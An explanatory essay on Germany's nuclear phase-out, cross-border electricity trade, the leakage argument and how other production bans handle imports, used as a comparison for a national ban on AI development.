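# Germany's nuclear phase-out and imported electricity as a comparison for a national ban on AI

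## Germany's closures, European power trade and the leakage argument

Germany's nuclear phase-out ended electricity generation from reactors, which had supplied roughly a quarter of the country's electricity before 2011. The last three reactors closed on 15 April 2023. The phase-out law forbids running nuclear power plants in Germany, but Germans can still buy electricity from neighbouring countries, several of which run reactors as well as coal and gas plants. In 2025, Germany imported 76.2 terawatt hours of electricity and exported 54.3, according to the regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026).

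An obvious objection is that Germany has merely moved its nuclear generation abroad and still uses the power. Judging this objection requires knowing the history of the phase-out, which shows what would have run without the ban, and how the European market selects which plants run.

### From the agreement of 2000 to April 2023

Germans had protested against reactors since the 1970s, and fallout from the Chernobyl accident of 1986 hardened public opposition. In 1998 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office and began to negotiate a nuclear phase-out with the electricity companies. The government and the companies initialled an agreement on 14 June 2000 (Bundesregierung, 2000).

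The agreement gave each reactor an amount of electricity it could still produce from 1 January 2000, rather than setting a general closing date. The right to operate ended when the reactor had used up that amount. The negotiators assumed a normal life of 32 years. They averaged each plant's annual output over its five best years between 1990 and 1999, added 5.5 percent, and multiplied the result by the years it had left. A reactor with an average of 10 terawatt hours a year and 15 years left would have received about 158 terawatt hours. Companies could transfer these amounts between plants, generally from older to newer ones, so a newer reactor could run beyond 32 years while an older one closed sooner.

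The coalition parties introduced the bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur geordneten Beendigung der Kernenergienutzung* (2001), in September 2001. The amended Atomic Energy Act followed in April 2002 and also banned new nuclear power plants. Two old reactors, Stade and Obrigheim, closed under it in 2003 and 2005.

A new centre-right government then partly reversed course. It described nuclear power as a bridge to renewable energy, and in December 2010 parliament extended the reactors' lives. Plants that had started up by 1980 got 8 more years and younger ones got 14, according to *Operating times and electricity volumes of German nuclear power plants* from BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety. The ban on new construction stayed. *German nuclear phase-out* (Berghmans, 2011) estimates that the last reactor would have run until December 2033.

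The extension was about three months old when a tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan on 11 March 2011 and three reactor cores melted down. Three days later the German government announced a moratorium and suspended operation of the seven oldest reactors. An eighth, Krümmel, was already off the grid. After an ethics commission advised that Germany could leave nuclear power within a decade, parliament cancelled the extension and restored the 2002 amounts. It also set a closing date for every reactor, which no earlier law had done. When the new act came into force on 6 August 2011, the eight idle reactors lost their permission to generate. BASE's *After Fukushima* lists these eight reactors and most of the later closures. The capacities below are from Berghmans.

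| End of operation | Reactors | Net capacity |
|---|---|---|
| August 2011 (all idle since March or earlier) | Biblis A, Biblis B, Neckarwestheim 1, Brunsbüttel, Isar 1, Unterweser, Philippsburg 1, Krümmel | 8.4 GW |
| 2015 | Grafenrheinfeld | 1.3 GW |
| 2017 | Gundremmingen B | 1.3 GW |
| 2019 | Philippsburg 2 | 1.4 GW |
| End of 2021 | Grohnde, Gundremmingen C, Brokdorf | 4.1 GW |
| 15 April 2023 | Isar 2, Emsland, Neckarwestheim 2 | 4.0 GW |

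The first row slightly overstates the supply lost in 2011, because about 2.1 of the 8.4 gigawatts were already offline when the moratorium began. Krümmel had been shut down since 2009 after repeated breakdowns, and Brunsbüttel was also out of service.

The companies challenged the 2011 act in court. Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, upheld most of it in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016). The legislature could withdraw the extension without paying for the lost years, but it owed a settlement for some of the 2002 amounts that companies could no longer use, and for investments they had made in reliance on the 2010 law.

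The last three reactors were due to close on 31 December 2022, but on 11 November, during that year's energy crisis, the Bundestag voted to let them keep running (BASE, *Nuclear safety*). The extension lasted three and a half months.

These policy reversals make it harder to say how much nuclear electricity the ban removed. The answer depends on the counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the policy, and there are at least three candidates. The 2011 act took away an average of twelve years per reactor compared with the 2010 law, but much less compared with the 2002 law, under which the reactors were already using up their allotted amounts of electricity. People who object to the phase-out itself will compare it with a Germany that never adopted one.

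### How the market chooses which plants run

Gigawatts (GW) measure how fast a plant can produce electricity, and terawatt hours (TWh) measure how much it produces. A one-gigawatt plant running at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year produces 8.76 TWh. Germany's last three reactors, with a combined capacity of about 4 GW, generated 34.7 TWh in 2022, about 6 percent of the country's electricity, according to the industry association KernD.

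Power exchanges call on plants in order of running cost, cheapest first, a ranking known as the merit order. Wind and solar plants come first because they burn no fuel. Reactors come soon after, followed by coal and gas plants, whose order changes with the prices of fuel and carbon permits. The most expensive plant needed in a given hour is the marginal plant. It raises its output when demand rises a little, and, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *Wholesale prices* explains, its running cost generally sets the exchange price for everyone. When a reactor is removed, plants with higher running costs replace its output, whatever fuel they burn.

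Those plants may stand in another country. Belgium, France and the Netherlands linked their day-ahead markets in 2006, and Germany and Luxembourg joined in 2010, a year before the first eight closures. Under this arrangement, known as market coupling, buyers and sellers bid in their own zone, and a joint auction meets each zone's demand with the cheapest offers from any zone until the cross-border lines are full. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Cross-border electricity trade* adds that prices converge if the lines have spare capacity. The auction now covers most of Europe. ENTSO-E's *What is Single Day-Ahead Coupling?*, a guide from the association of European grid operators, describes a single algorithm that uses all the bids and grid limits to compute the next day's prices and flows, in 15-minute steps since autumn 2025.

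An invented example with two countries shows what a closure does in such a market. Country A closes its reactors and country B keeps its own. A line with a capacity of 3 GW connects the two countries. Each country uses 10 GW in a busy hour and 7 GW in a quiet hour. The last four columns give each plant's output in GW.

| Plants | Running cost per MWh | Capacity | Busy hour, before | Busy hour, after | Quiet hour, before | Quiet hour, after |
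|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wind | €0 | 3 GW | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A: nuclear | €10 | 4 GW | 4 | closed | 4 | closed |
| A: coal | €50 | 5 GW | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| A: gas | €90 | 4 GW | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: nuclear | €12 | 9 GW | 9 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| B: gas | €70 | 5 GW | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the busy hour, country A used to export 1 GW. After the closure it imports 2 GW, and the price in both countries rises from €50 to €70. B's gas plants supply all of the extra electricity, because its reactors were already at full capacity and produce the same amount as before. Berghmans made the same point about France in 2011: when French reactors are at full capacity, additional German demand is met by French gas, oil or coal. Anyone who labels A's imports by B's average mix will call them mostly nuclear, however, because three quarters of B's electricity still comes from reactors.

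In the quiet hour B's reactors had room to spare, and here A's closure does raise nuclear output next door, by 2 GW.

The line's capacity also matters. If it could carry only 1 GW, country A would have to start its own gas plants in the busy hour, and its price would rise to €90 while B's stayed at €70. The example gives no estimate for Germany, because it holds demand fixed and real markets have many zones and plants that cannot switch on and off at will. It does show that you cannot tell which plant produced more because of a purchase just by knowing which country the import came from, or even the mix of plants there.

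### Leakage, and what does not count as leakage

The term "leakage" comes from climate policy. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel on climate science, defined carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. A later IPCC definition, which the biodiversity panel IPBES reproduces in its glossary under *leakage effect*, specifies that the reduction is measured against a baseline and that the offsetting increase can occur through prices, trade, production or consumption.

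The idea carries over to any restricted activity. Leakage is the rise in a restricted activity abroad that is caused by restricting it at home, and the leakage rate puts a number on it:

leakage rate = extra output abroad caused by the ban ÷ output the ban removed at home

If a ban removes 100 units at home and the leakage rate is 30 percent, the world total falls by 70. At 100 percent the total stays the same, and above 100 percent it rises. Some climate models have produced rates above 100 percent, but the IPCC considered them unlikely in practice. *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, an issue brief from the American research institute Resources for the Future, notes that cutting emissions by 100 tons at home is still a net gain if they rise by 95 tons abroad, though few politicians would want to defend that result.

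For the two countries, the formula gives a nuclear leakage rate of zero in the busy hour and 50 percent in the quiet one (2 GW gained abroad for 4 GW lost at home). If all electricity is counted, the rate in the busy hour is 75 percent. A leakage rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which output it counts. For a law aimed at the dangers of reactors, nuclear output is the natural choice. The extra gas that B burns is a real drawback of A's decision, but it does not move any reactor risk to B.

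Country A's coal plants also produce more, by 1 GW in the busy hour and 2 GW in the quiet one. This is domestic substitution, in which another activity at home replaces the banned one. It can do serious harm and may make a ban not worthwhile, but it doesn't involve foreign suppliers. Refusing the imports would make it worse, because A would burn even more coal and gas. Germany seems to have had both domestic substitution and a shift in trade. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, found that coal-fired generation and net electricity imports (imports minus exports) replaced most of the nuclear output lost between 2011 and 2017.

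Trading partners can also change while total output stays the same. Resources for the Future calls this reshuffling, as when exporters send their cleanest goods to the country with strict rules and sell the dirtier ones elsewhere. Something similar happens when a foreign reactor that would have run anyway starts selling to Germany and its former customer turns to gas. The brief counts reshuffling as a form of leakage, but the definition used here excludes it because nobody produces more of the restricted good.

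The definition counts only production abroad that the ban caused, which is hard to show because production also rises for other reasons, such as growing demand. Resources for the Future reports that models run before a policy takes effect usually predict more leakage than later studies find, which is a reason to be wary of forecasts. Leakage is easier to study in electricity than in steel or cement because grid operators publish hourly data on generation and cross-border flows.

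### The argument in four steps

With these terms the objection to Germany's policy can be set out as an argument about bans in general:

1. A ban stops production at home, but demand remains.
2. Foreign suppliers can meet that demand.
3. Meeting it makes them produce more than they otherwise would.
4. The harm the ban targets arises wherever production or use takes place.

Therefore the ban moves the harm and does not reduce it.

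For electricity, the first two steps look fairly safe. Higher prices reduce demand a little, but households and factories do not give up electricity because a reactor has closed. Cross-border lines limit foreign supply, but Berghmans put Germany's limit in 2011 at around 15 GW, well above the capacity that closed that year. Only a comparison with what would have happened without the closures can establish the third step, that production abroad rose. This step is easy to skip because a purchase from abroad looks like proof of extra production there, but in the busy hour of the example, it does not show that foreign nuclear plants produced more. The fourth step concerns the purpose of the ban, which trade statistics cannot settle.

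Even if all four steps hold, they do not fully support the conclusion. Step 3 requires only that foreign suppliers produce more, but to cancel the ban's benefit they would have to produce about as much as it removed, at about the same harm per unit. With a leakage rate of 50 percent, half the reduction in harm would remain if reactors on both sides of the border were equally dangerous, and none would remain if the foreign reactors were twice as dangerous.

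A state that forbids companies to train or run a class of AI models on its territory faces the same argument if its firms can still buy the same services from abroad. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), systems developed in one jurisdiction are often deployed in others, and the harm may fall outside the country of origin. OpenAI has warned that differences in regulation will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes this line of argument. Much of the disagreement is about step 3, which is how much of the activity a ban stops at home would start up elsewhere because of it.

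## What the German ban forbids and how other bans treat imports

After a ban, foreign suppliers can meet the remaining demand only if the law allows it. A legislature that objects to a product can forbid domestic production, stop domestic firms from supplying inputs to foreign makers, restrict imports, or forbid sale or use.

England and Wales, for example, outlawed fur farming in 2000, but shops there may still sell most imported fur. California has banned the sale of new fur products since 2023, whatever their origin. Neither law stops a local firm from exporting feed or cages to fur farms.

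The English law is a production ban, which forbids making something inside a country but not buying or using it. California has a consumption ban, which forbids selling or using something inside a country, wherever it comes from. A country with a production ban can also add an import rule, which prohibits or sets conditions on importing what nobody may make at home. Import rules and consumption bans overlap in practice, because a foreign firm has little reason to ship what it cannot sell. For example, the EU's AI Act covers foreign providers by regulating what they place on the EU market.

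The four-step argument has most force against a production ban that stands alone, because no legal barrier then separates foreign suppliers from domestic buyers.

### What the Atomic Energy Act ends

Germany's phase-out law is a fairly narrow ban on production. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Atomgesetz* (1959), the official text of the Atomic Energy Act as amended to August 2021, requires a licence for any plant that produces, processes or splits nuclear fuel. But in FAOLEX's English version, *Act on the peaceful utilization of atomic energy* (1959), "no further licences will be issued" for reactors that generate electricity commercially or for plants that reprocess spent fuel.

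Existing reactors lost their operating rights under the allowances and closing dates already described, and their owners must dismantle them without delay. *Fragen zur Genehmigung von Atomkraftwerken* (2024), a paper by the Bundestag's research service, discusses the licence ban and the lapsed operating rights separately. A closed reactor has lost its old right and no authority may grant it a new licence, so restarting it would require a change in the law.

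Both provisions apply only to the commercial generation of electricity. Research reactors fall outside them, and so do factories that make nuclear fuel.

Neither provision covers imported electricity. Section 3 of the act requires an import permit only for nuclear fuel, which section 2 defines as fissile material such as plutonium 239 or enriched uranium, so electricity from a French reactor does not need one. Another German law, the Energy Industry Act, presupposes that people buy nuclear power, since it requires suppliers to tell customers how much of it is in their mix.

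The purpose clause is a little less clear. The government's draft of the phase-out law, reproduced by Energie-Chronik, replaced the act's original aim of promoting nuclear energy with the aim of ending its use for commercial electricity generation. The clause refers to use for generating electricity, and the provisions that carry it out apply only to people who build or run plants in Germany, though someone could argue that a German customer of a French reactor also "uses" nuclear energy.

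Parliament did stop German power companies from buying one nuclear service abroad. They used to send spent fuel to La Hague in France and Sellafield in Britain for reprocessing, which separates out reusable uranium and plutonium. The 2002 amendment barred new reprocessing plants in Germany and also forbade the companies to hand over spent fuel for reprocessing from 1 July 2005, which ended new deliveries abroad. Such a rule is easy to enforce because spent fuel travels in a small number of heavily guarded containers, and each shipment needs a permit. Imported electricity, by contrast, can't be sorted by source at the border because power from many plants mixes in the grid.

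### Fuel for reactors abroad

Two German factories still supply reactors in other countries. The first, at Gronau near the Dutch border, enriches uranium. About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and most reactors need 3.5 to 5 percent. Gronau's centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium as a gas, which moves the slightly heavier uranium-238 toward the outer wall.

The Gronau plant is licensed for 4.5 million separative work units a year, according to World Nuclear News' *German uranium oxide storage facility commissioned* (2026). These units measure the effort needed to separate the two isotopes. A one-gigawatt reactor needs very roughly 120,000 units a year, so at full capacity Gronau could serve more than 35 such reactors, about twice the 17 that Germany had at the start of 2011. Actual output may be lower. The by-product, depleted uranium, goes to France and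 Britain for conversion into a more stable oxide. It can then return to Gronau, where the operator, Urenco, formally opened a store in October 2026. The state government had required a hall for up to 59,000 tonnes.

The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and the German power companies RWE and E.ON share the rest. The German government may soon buy the two companies' stake. Nieuws.nl's *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen* (2026) cites a report in the newspaper Welt that Berlin was willing to pay €4 billion for it. Stenlund (2026), in *Tysklands energiplan*, citing the business daily Handelsblatt, says the aim is to keep a strategically important fuel producer under European control. Both accounts rely on unnamed insiders. If the purchase goes ahead, Germany will own a third of a company that enriches uranium for reactors in other countries, despite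 having closed its own.

The second factory is in Lingen, the town where the Emsland reactor ran until April 2023. It belongs to Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a subsidiary of the French company Framatome, and its roughly 400 employees make fuel rods and assemblies for customers worldwide. In March 2022 Advanced Nuclear Fuels applied to make fuel under licence from the Russian state corporation Rosatom for the VVER-1000, a Soviet-designed reactor used in Bulgaria and the Czech Republic.

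The environment ministry of Lower Saxony, acting for the federal government, granted the permit in July 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *Approval for VVER fuel production in Germany* (2026), the ministry found no legal grounds in the Atomic Energy Act for refusing. The permit generally bars Rosatom staff from the factory and requires workers to check every finished fuel rod from Russia for tampering. Lehner (2026) reports in *Moscow-linked nuclear project in Germany gets green light* that a new federal safety assessment played a key part in the decision. The state's environment minister, Christian Meyer of the Greens, called the Russian involvement fundamentally wrong.

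By October the factory was preparing for production, as ntv's *Brennelementfabrik bereitet Produktion vor* (2026) reported. On 11 November the higher administrative court in Lüneburg rejected urgent applications from a local resident and an environmental group. Nobody can appeal against this ruling, but the main case continues, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Gericht weist Eilanträge gegen Fertigung russischer Brennelemente in Lingen ab*. A week later two campaign groups, BUND and Ausgestrahlt, filed their grounds in that case, disputing the state's central claim that it had to grant approval (Matthies, *Brennelementefabrik Lingen*, 2026).

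The act's wording gives the groups some support. Section 3 requires the authorities to issue an export permit once the applicant meets the conditions. Section 7 only forbids them to license a plant that fails the conditions, and German lawyers usually read this as leaving some room to refuse a plant that meets them.

Nuclear fuel also needs an export permit, but the conditions hardly mention the foreign reactor. The exporter must be reliable, and the use of the fuel must not endanger Germany's international obligations or its internal or external security. Opponents have argued that ageing reactors just across the border, such as those at Doel and Tihange in Belgium, endanger Germany's internal security. In their 2018 coalition agreement, the governing parties promised to look for a legally sound way to keep German fuel out of foreign plants whose safety they doubted, but no general export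 ban followed.

Campaigners see an inconsistency in Germany closing its own reactors while fuelling reactors elsewhere, and this has some weight as a criticism of Germany's motives. Judging whether closing the two factories would reduce nuclear generation abroad requires a counterfactual, as it does for the reactor closures, because reactor operators can buy fuel from other suppliers. Framatome reportedly now plans to make fuel in Romans-sur-Isère, France, for the smaller VVER-440 reactors, having first intended to make it in Lingen. An export ban would probably delay some operators and raise their costs, but it would keep a reactor switched off only if nobody else could supply that type of fuel.

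### What EU law allows

Germany could not simply ban imports of nuclear electricity from its EU neighbours. Article 194 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union protects each member state's right to choose between energy sources and to decide the general structure of its energy supply. That right covers a decision to use nuclear power as well as a ban on producing it. When Austria challenged British state aid for the Hinkley Point C reactors, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that a member state is free to include nuclear power in its energy mix.

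Trade between member states falls under other articles. Article 34 forbids member states to restrict imports of goods from one another, and the Court confirmed in *Almelo* (1994) that electricity is a good. Article 36 allows exceptions on grounds such as public security or the protection of human life and health, and the Court also accepts environmental protection. A state that relies on an exception must show that its measure suits the aim and goes no further than necessary.

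A ban on French nuclear electricity would have trouble passing that test. If French reactors would run at full capacity anyway, as B's do in the busy hour of the two-country example, refusing their output would not change the accident risk. The legal question therefore depends on step 3 of the argument. Germany would have a better case if it could show that its purchases keep a foreign reactor open or help pay for a new one.

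Another difficulty is the *ČEZ* judgment of 2009, which suggests that a member state cannot treat a neighbour's properly licensed reactor as unlawful just because of where it stands. The province of Upper Austria had asked an Austrian court for an order against radiation risks from the Temelín reactors in the Czech Republic. Austrian law shielded plants with an Austrian licence from such orders, but not plants with a foreign one. The Court of Justice held that this was discrimination and rejected the protection of life and health as a justification. It decided the case under the Euratom Treaty, the EU's separate treaty on nuclear energy, so the judgment is only an analogy for a ban on electricity. No member state seems to have banned nuclear electricity from another, so the Court has never ruled directly on such a ban.

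States have more freedom in what they support. In *PreussenElektra* (2001) the Court allowed Germany to require power companies to buy renewable electricity from producers in their own area, and in *Ålands Vindkraft* (2014) it allowed Sweden to limit a subsidy scheme to plants in Sweden. In the first judgment, the Court noted that the source of electricity is hard to determine once it is in the grid.

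A state must still treat imports fairly despite this difficulty. Finland used to tax domestic electricity at rates that depended on how it was generated, but it charged a flat rate on imports because the authorities could not establish their source. In *Outokumpu* (1998) the Court ruled against the flat rate because it was sometimes higher than the lowest domestic rate and importers had no chance to prove that they qualified for the lower one. A state that wanted to exclude only nuclear electricity would presumably have to give importers a chance to prove that their electricity came from other sources.

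The market's rules also leave little room for a country to filter imports by fuel. The joint European auction does not sort cross-border flows by fuel. EU rules on the internal electricity market require grid operators to make at least 70 percent of the relevant line capacity available for trade between zones, within the limits of secure operation, so an operator could not lawfully close a line because of the type of power plants on the other side.

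### Three import rules

Other production bans have come with import restrictions. The table compares the German phase-out with two such bans, and with a Lithuanian rule that restricts imports without a matching domestic ban.

| Case | Making it at home | Supplying inputs abroad | Buying it in | Using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: nuclear electricity | Forbidden | Allowed with a permit | Allowed | Allowed |
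| Austria: nuclear electricity | Forbidden | No transport of reactor fuel, unless international obligations require it | Allowed from EU states; limits on some non-EU plants | Allowed, with full labelling |
| Lithuania: electricity from Belarus | No matching ban | Not the aim of the rule | Forbidden | No separate ban |
| Germany: embryonic stem cells | Forbidden | Stem Cell Act limited to acts in Germany since 2008 | Only older lines, with a permit | Research only, with a permit |

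Austria had finished a reactor at Zwentendorf when voters rejected nuclear power on 5 November 1978 by 50.5 to 49.5 percent. That December, parliament banned generating electricity from nuclear fission, and the reactor never ran. A constitutional act of 1999 confirmed the ban. It also forbids moving fissile material through Austria for use in power reactors, so a factory like the one in Lingen could hardly operate there. The act does not mention imported electricity.

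When Austria opened its power market around the turn of the century, its electricity legislation restricted contracts with producers outside the EU whose plants did not meet modern safety standards. The reactors that worried Austrians most were in the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Slovenia. When all four countries joined the EU on 1 May 2004, the restriction stopped applying to those reactors, and the countries' electricity could be traded freely within the EU.

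Labelling has lasted longer. A plant can receive a guarantee of origin, an electronic certificate that names the energy source, for every megawatt hour it generates. Since 2015 Austrian suppliers have needed these certificates for all the electricity they sell to final customers, so they can no longer label any of it as being of unknown origin. But suppliers can trade certificates separately from electricity. A supplier can buy power on the exchange while Czech reactors are running, add certificates from a Norwegian hydroelectric plant, and correctly label the electricity as hydropower.

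Austria's system establishes the origin of electricity by tracing certificates instead of the electricity itself. It makes sure that no two customers claim the same megawatt hour of hydropower. It also lets people who dislike nuclear power withhold a small payment from it. It does not change which plants run in a given hour, and its effect on what companies build depends on the price of the certificates, which has usually been low compared with the price of electricity.

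Lithuania tried to keep out electricity from the Astravets nuclear plant in Belarus, where Rosatom built two reactors about 50 kilometres from Vilnius. In April 2017, parliament passed a law that closed the Lithuanian market to electricity from non-EU countries with unsafe nuclear plants, and in June it declared Astravets unsafe and a threat to national security. The law covered all electricity crossing the border from Belarus, so nobody had to show which Belarusian plant had produced a particular delivery. When Astravets first fed power into the grid on 3 November 2020, the Lithuanian grid operator, Litgrid, cut the capacity for trade with Belarus to zero.

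Trade between Russia and Latvia continued, and Latvia belongs to the same Baltic electricity market as Lithuania. Lithuanian politicians complained that Belarusian power was still reaching Lithuanian customers by this route. They had reason to suspect this because Belarus and Russia shared a grid. A Russian company could resell electricity from Astravets, or it could use that electricity in Russia and sell the output of Russian plants to Latvia. The second practice is reshuffling as defined earlier, and a certificate of Russian origin would not have prevented it, since the certificate would have been true. Lithuania also could not easily block purchases from Latvia, because the EU treaties allow goods that have lawfully entered one member state from outside to circulate in the others.

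Closing Lithuania's own border was therefore not enough. The other Baltic states also had to stop buying, and this happened for a different reason. In May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the power exchange Nord Pool ended trade in Russian electricity in the Baltic states. The three countries' grids were still synchronized with those of Russia and Belarus, so some electricity kept crossing the border without being sold. That ended in February 2025, when they disconnected and joined the continental European grid. Lithuania needed almost eight years from the first law, and a good deal of new infrastructure, to gain control over the electricity crossing its border.

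The German rule on embryonic stem cells challenges step 3 of the argument. These cells can develop into any tissue of the body, and obtaining them has usually meant destroying a human embryo a few days old. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 makes that a crime. But it did not cover cells already obtained abroad, and German scientists began asking to import them around 2000.

Parliament responded with the Stem Cell Act, in force since 1 July 2002. Its stated aim is to keep Germany from prompting anyone to derive embryonic stem cells or to create embryos for that purpose. The act forbids importing or using the cells, except for approved research. In the original version, the cells had to come from a line, meaning a population of cells that a laboratory keeps growing in culture or stores frozen, that existed before 1 January 2002. The embryo had to be left over from fertility treatment,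 and the donors could not have received payment. The research must also serve important aims that scientists cannot expect to reach with other cells. The Robert Koch Institute, a federal health agency, decides on each application after hearing an ethics commission. Anyone who imports or uses the cells without a permit risks up to three years in prison.

The cut-off date is meant to bring the leakage rate close to zero. If a laboratory in Israel destroyed an embryo in 2000, an order from Bonn in 2003 cannot have caused it. The cells also multiply, so the laboratory can supply a new customer without using another embryo. If a German customer could order cells from any line, including future ones, that demand might give someone a reason to derive new lines.

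The cutoff date does not satisfy people who object to any benefit from destroying embryos. They think a country that punishes this destruction should not do research with the results, no matter when the embryos were destroyed. The rule addresses only the objection that Germany causes destruction abroad, and the Bundestag majority of 2002 accepted that as a compromise.

Scientists soon complained about the cut-off date. Many of the older stem cell lines had grown in contact with animal cells, which made them less suitable for medical work, and laboratories abroad had moved on to newer ones. In 2006 the DFG, Germany's main research funding body, called for the cut-off to be abolished. In 2008 parliament kept it but moved it to 1 May 2007.

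A cut-off date only prevents new production if producers believe it won't move. If foreign laboratories expect Germany to choose a later date every few years, they can derive a cell line today in the hope of eventually selling it to German customers. Parliament reduced this danger by choosing a new date that had already passed, so nobody could rush to meet it. Opponents replied that the first change made a second more likely. The change probably had little effect on foreign laboratories, since few German groups applied for permits, but the objection is sound in principle.

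A state could try the same method on electricity and admit nuclear power only from reactors that were already running when it closed its own. The date would be easy to check because reactor start-up dates are well known. But an old reactor with spare capacity can still raise its output for a foreign buyer, as B's reactors do in the quiet hour of the example, whereas selling cells from an old line takes no new embryo. The importing state would also have to know which reactor each delivery came from, and electricity from the grid doesn't come with a name and a documented history as a cell line does.

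## How much nuclear and fossil electricity Germany imports

Nuclear power had the largest share of Germany's electricity imports in 2025, at 22.0 percent, according to *The electricity market in 2025* (2026), an annual review from SMARD, the regulator's data platform. That share is calculated, and other reasonable methods give different figures. Even the total amount Germany imports depends on the counting method.

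### From export surplus to net imports

For most of the phase-out, Germany exported more electricity than it imported. In 2010, before the first eight closures, the surplus was about 15 TWh. It shrank to about 4 TWh in 2011, but rose to about 20 TWh in 2012 and kept growing as Germany added wind and solar plants while still running many coal plants. *Stromimport, Stromexport und Stromhandelssaldo* (2026), a chart from the federal environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), shows that the surplus peaked at 52.5 TWh in 2017. Nine of the 17 reactors had closed by then.

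In 2022 Germany exported 26.8 TWh more electricity than it imported. *Electricity generation in Germany in 2025* (Burger and Gandhi, 2026), a data review from the Fraunhofer solar research institute, explains that high wholesale prices led German coal and gas plants to produce for export that year, while many French reactors were out of service. In 2023 Germany became a net importer for the first time since 2002 (Schäfer, Buckley and colleagues, *Where do Germany's electricity imports come from?*, 2025). Germany's last three reactors closed that April, but French nuclear output was also recovering, so the timing alone doesn't show what caused the change.

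Net imports rose to 28.3 TWh in 2024, when Germany imported 77.2 TWh and exported 48.9 TWh, according to the Bundesnetzagentur. In 2025 they fell to 21.9 TWh, just under 5 percent of the electricity drawn from the grid.

From January to September 2026, Germany imported 49.2 TWh of electricity and exported 48.8 TWh, according to figures from the Federal Statistical Office (Destatis) that Maksimenko (2026) reports in *Deutschlands Stromexporte legen deutlich zu*. Imports were 13.3 percent lower than a year earlier and exports were 25.5 percent higher, so net imports fell from about 18 TWh to 0.4 TWh.

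The direction of Germany's electricity trade changed with the seasons in 2026. Germany had net exports of 3.0 TWh in the first quarter, according to preliminary data from the energy industry association BDEW (*Stromerzeugung und -verbrauch in Deutschland*, 2026). It was a net importer again in the second quarter, according to SMARD's *The electricity market in the second quarter of 2026* (2026). In the third quarter, exports rose by 28.7 percent and imports fell by 28.3 percent, according to Destatis' *Stromerzeugung im 3. Quartal 2026*. IWR's *Deutschland im dritten Quartal 2026 wieder Netto-Stromexporteur* (2026) reports exports of 16.1 TWh and imports of 14.9 TWh. German plants fed 10.5 percent more electricity into the grid than a year before, mostly because of wind and solar power, while consumption hardly grew.

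### Why the official totals differ

Sources give at least five figures for Germany's net electricity imports in 2024. The regulator counts commercial trade, while Burger and Gandhi list both commercial trade and physical flows. An earlier edition of the industry table, BDEW's *Stromerzeugung und -verbrauch in Deutschland* (2025), uses the exchange balance from national energy statistics. Schäfer and colleagues treat Germany and Luxembourg as a single area because they share one wholesale price.

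| What the series counts | Net imports 2024 (TWh) | Net imports 2025 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial trade, Germany with Luxembourg | 31.9 | – |
| Physical flows, Germany with Luxembourg | 28.9 | – |
| Commercial trade, Germany | 28.3 | 21.9 |
| Physical flows, Germany | 24.8 | 21.3 |
| Exchange balance in national statistics | 24.3 | 18.3 (preliminary) |

Commercial import figures cover scheduled trade, while physical figures are meter readings from the cross-border lines. The two can differ a lot at a single border because electricity spreads over every available path, so part of a French delivery to Germany may travel through Belgium or Switzerland. Most of these differences cancel out across all borders. In 2025, Germany's commercial imports were 76.2 TWh and its physical imports were 76.5 TWh. The remaining difference is partly due to adjustments that grid operators make after trading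 ends.

Trade with Luxembourg accounts for most of the gap between the areas. Luxembourg bought 3.5 TWh from Germany in 2025 and sold almost nothing back. Statistics for Germany alone count this electricity as an export, which lowers German net imports, while statistics for the joint area count it as domestic consumption.

National statistics follow the state border, but the electricity market doesn't always. The Vianden pumped-storage plant, for example, is in Luxembourg but feeds directly into the German grid. The statistics also change as better data arrive. BDEW's figure of 18.3 TWh for 2025 dates from December 2025, while the environment agency's chart, based on data from February 2026, shows 18.8 TWh.

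Destatis's totals for the first nine months of 2026 come from trade data, as The Munich Eye's *Germany increases electricity exports despite being net importer* points out, but its third-quarter figures are physical flows. Subtracting the third-quarter figures from the nine-month totals would therefore not give a reliable figure for the first half of the year.

Switzerland causes another discrepancy because it does not take part in the joint European auction. For 2024, the auction results alone give net imports of 23.9 TWh for Germany and Luxembourg, 8 TWh less than the total for all commercial trade. The difference can be large in a single hour. At 8 a.m. on 12 December 2024, wind and solar plants supplied just over 1 GW of the 66.9 GW demanded. The auction had arranged net imports of 12.4 GW, but purchases from Switzerland and trades made after the auction raised them to 17.7 GW, about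 a quarter of demand.

### Counting the imports of one year

The table above lists net imports, which are imports minus exports. People who ask how much foreign electricity Germany uses usually want to know total imports, and estimates of these differ much more. Schäfer and colleagues applied several methods to hourly data for 2024.

Suppose that in one hour Germany buys 4 GWh from Denmark and 3 GWh from France, and sells 1 GWh to France and 3 GWh to Austria. (Trade can go both ways across a border in the same hour because traders keep dealing after the daily auction.) Adding up all purchases gives imports of 7 GWh. If sales to a neighbour cancel only purchases from that neighbour, France counts for 2 GWh and the total is 6 GWh. If all sales cancel purchases, the 3 GWh sold to Austria also come off and the total is 3 GWh.

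All of these answers are correct. A trader who pays for each delivery will prefer the first. The last suits someone who wants to know how much of Germany's demand its own power plants did not meet in that hour, because electricity that enters from Denmark while the same amount leaves for Austria does not add to Germany's supply.

For the whole of 2024 the methods give these totals:

| Method | What cancels out | Imports (TWh) |
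|---|---|---|
| Commercial flows | Nothing | 77.2 |
| Commercial flows, netted by border | Purchases and sales at the same border in the same hour | 66.9 |
| Flow tracing with local generation | Nothing, but the method uses physical flows | 62.3 |
| Net commercial imports | All purchases and sales in the same hour | 43.3 |
| Net physical imports | All inflows and outflows in the same hour | 40.8 |

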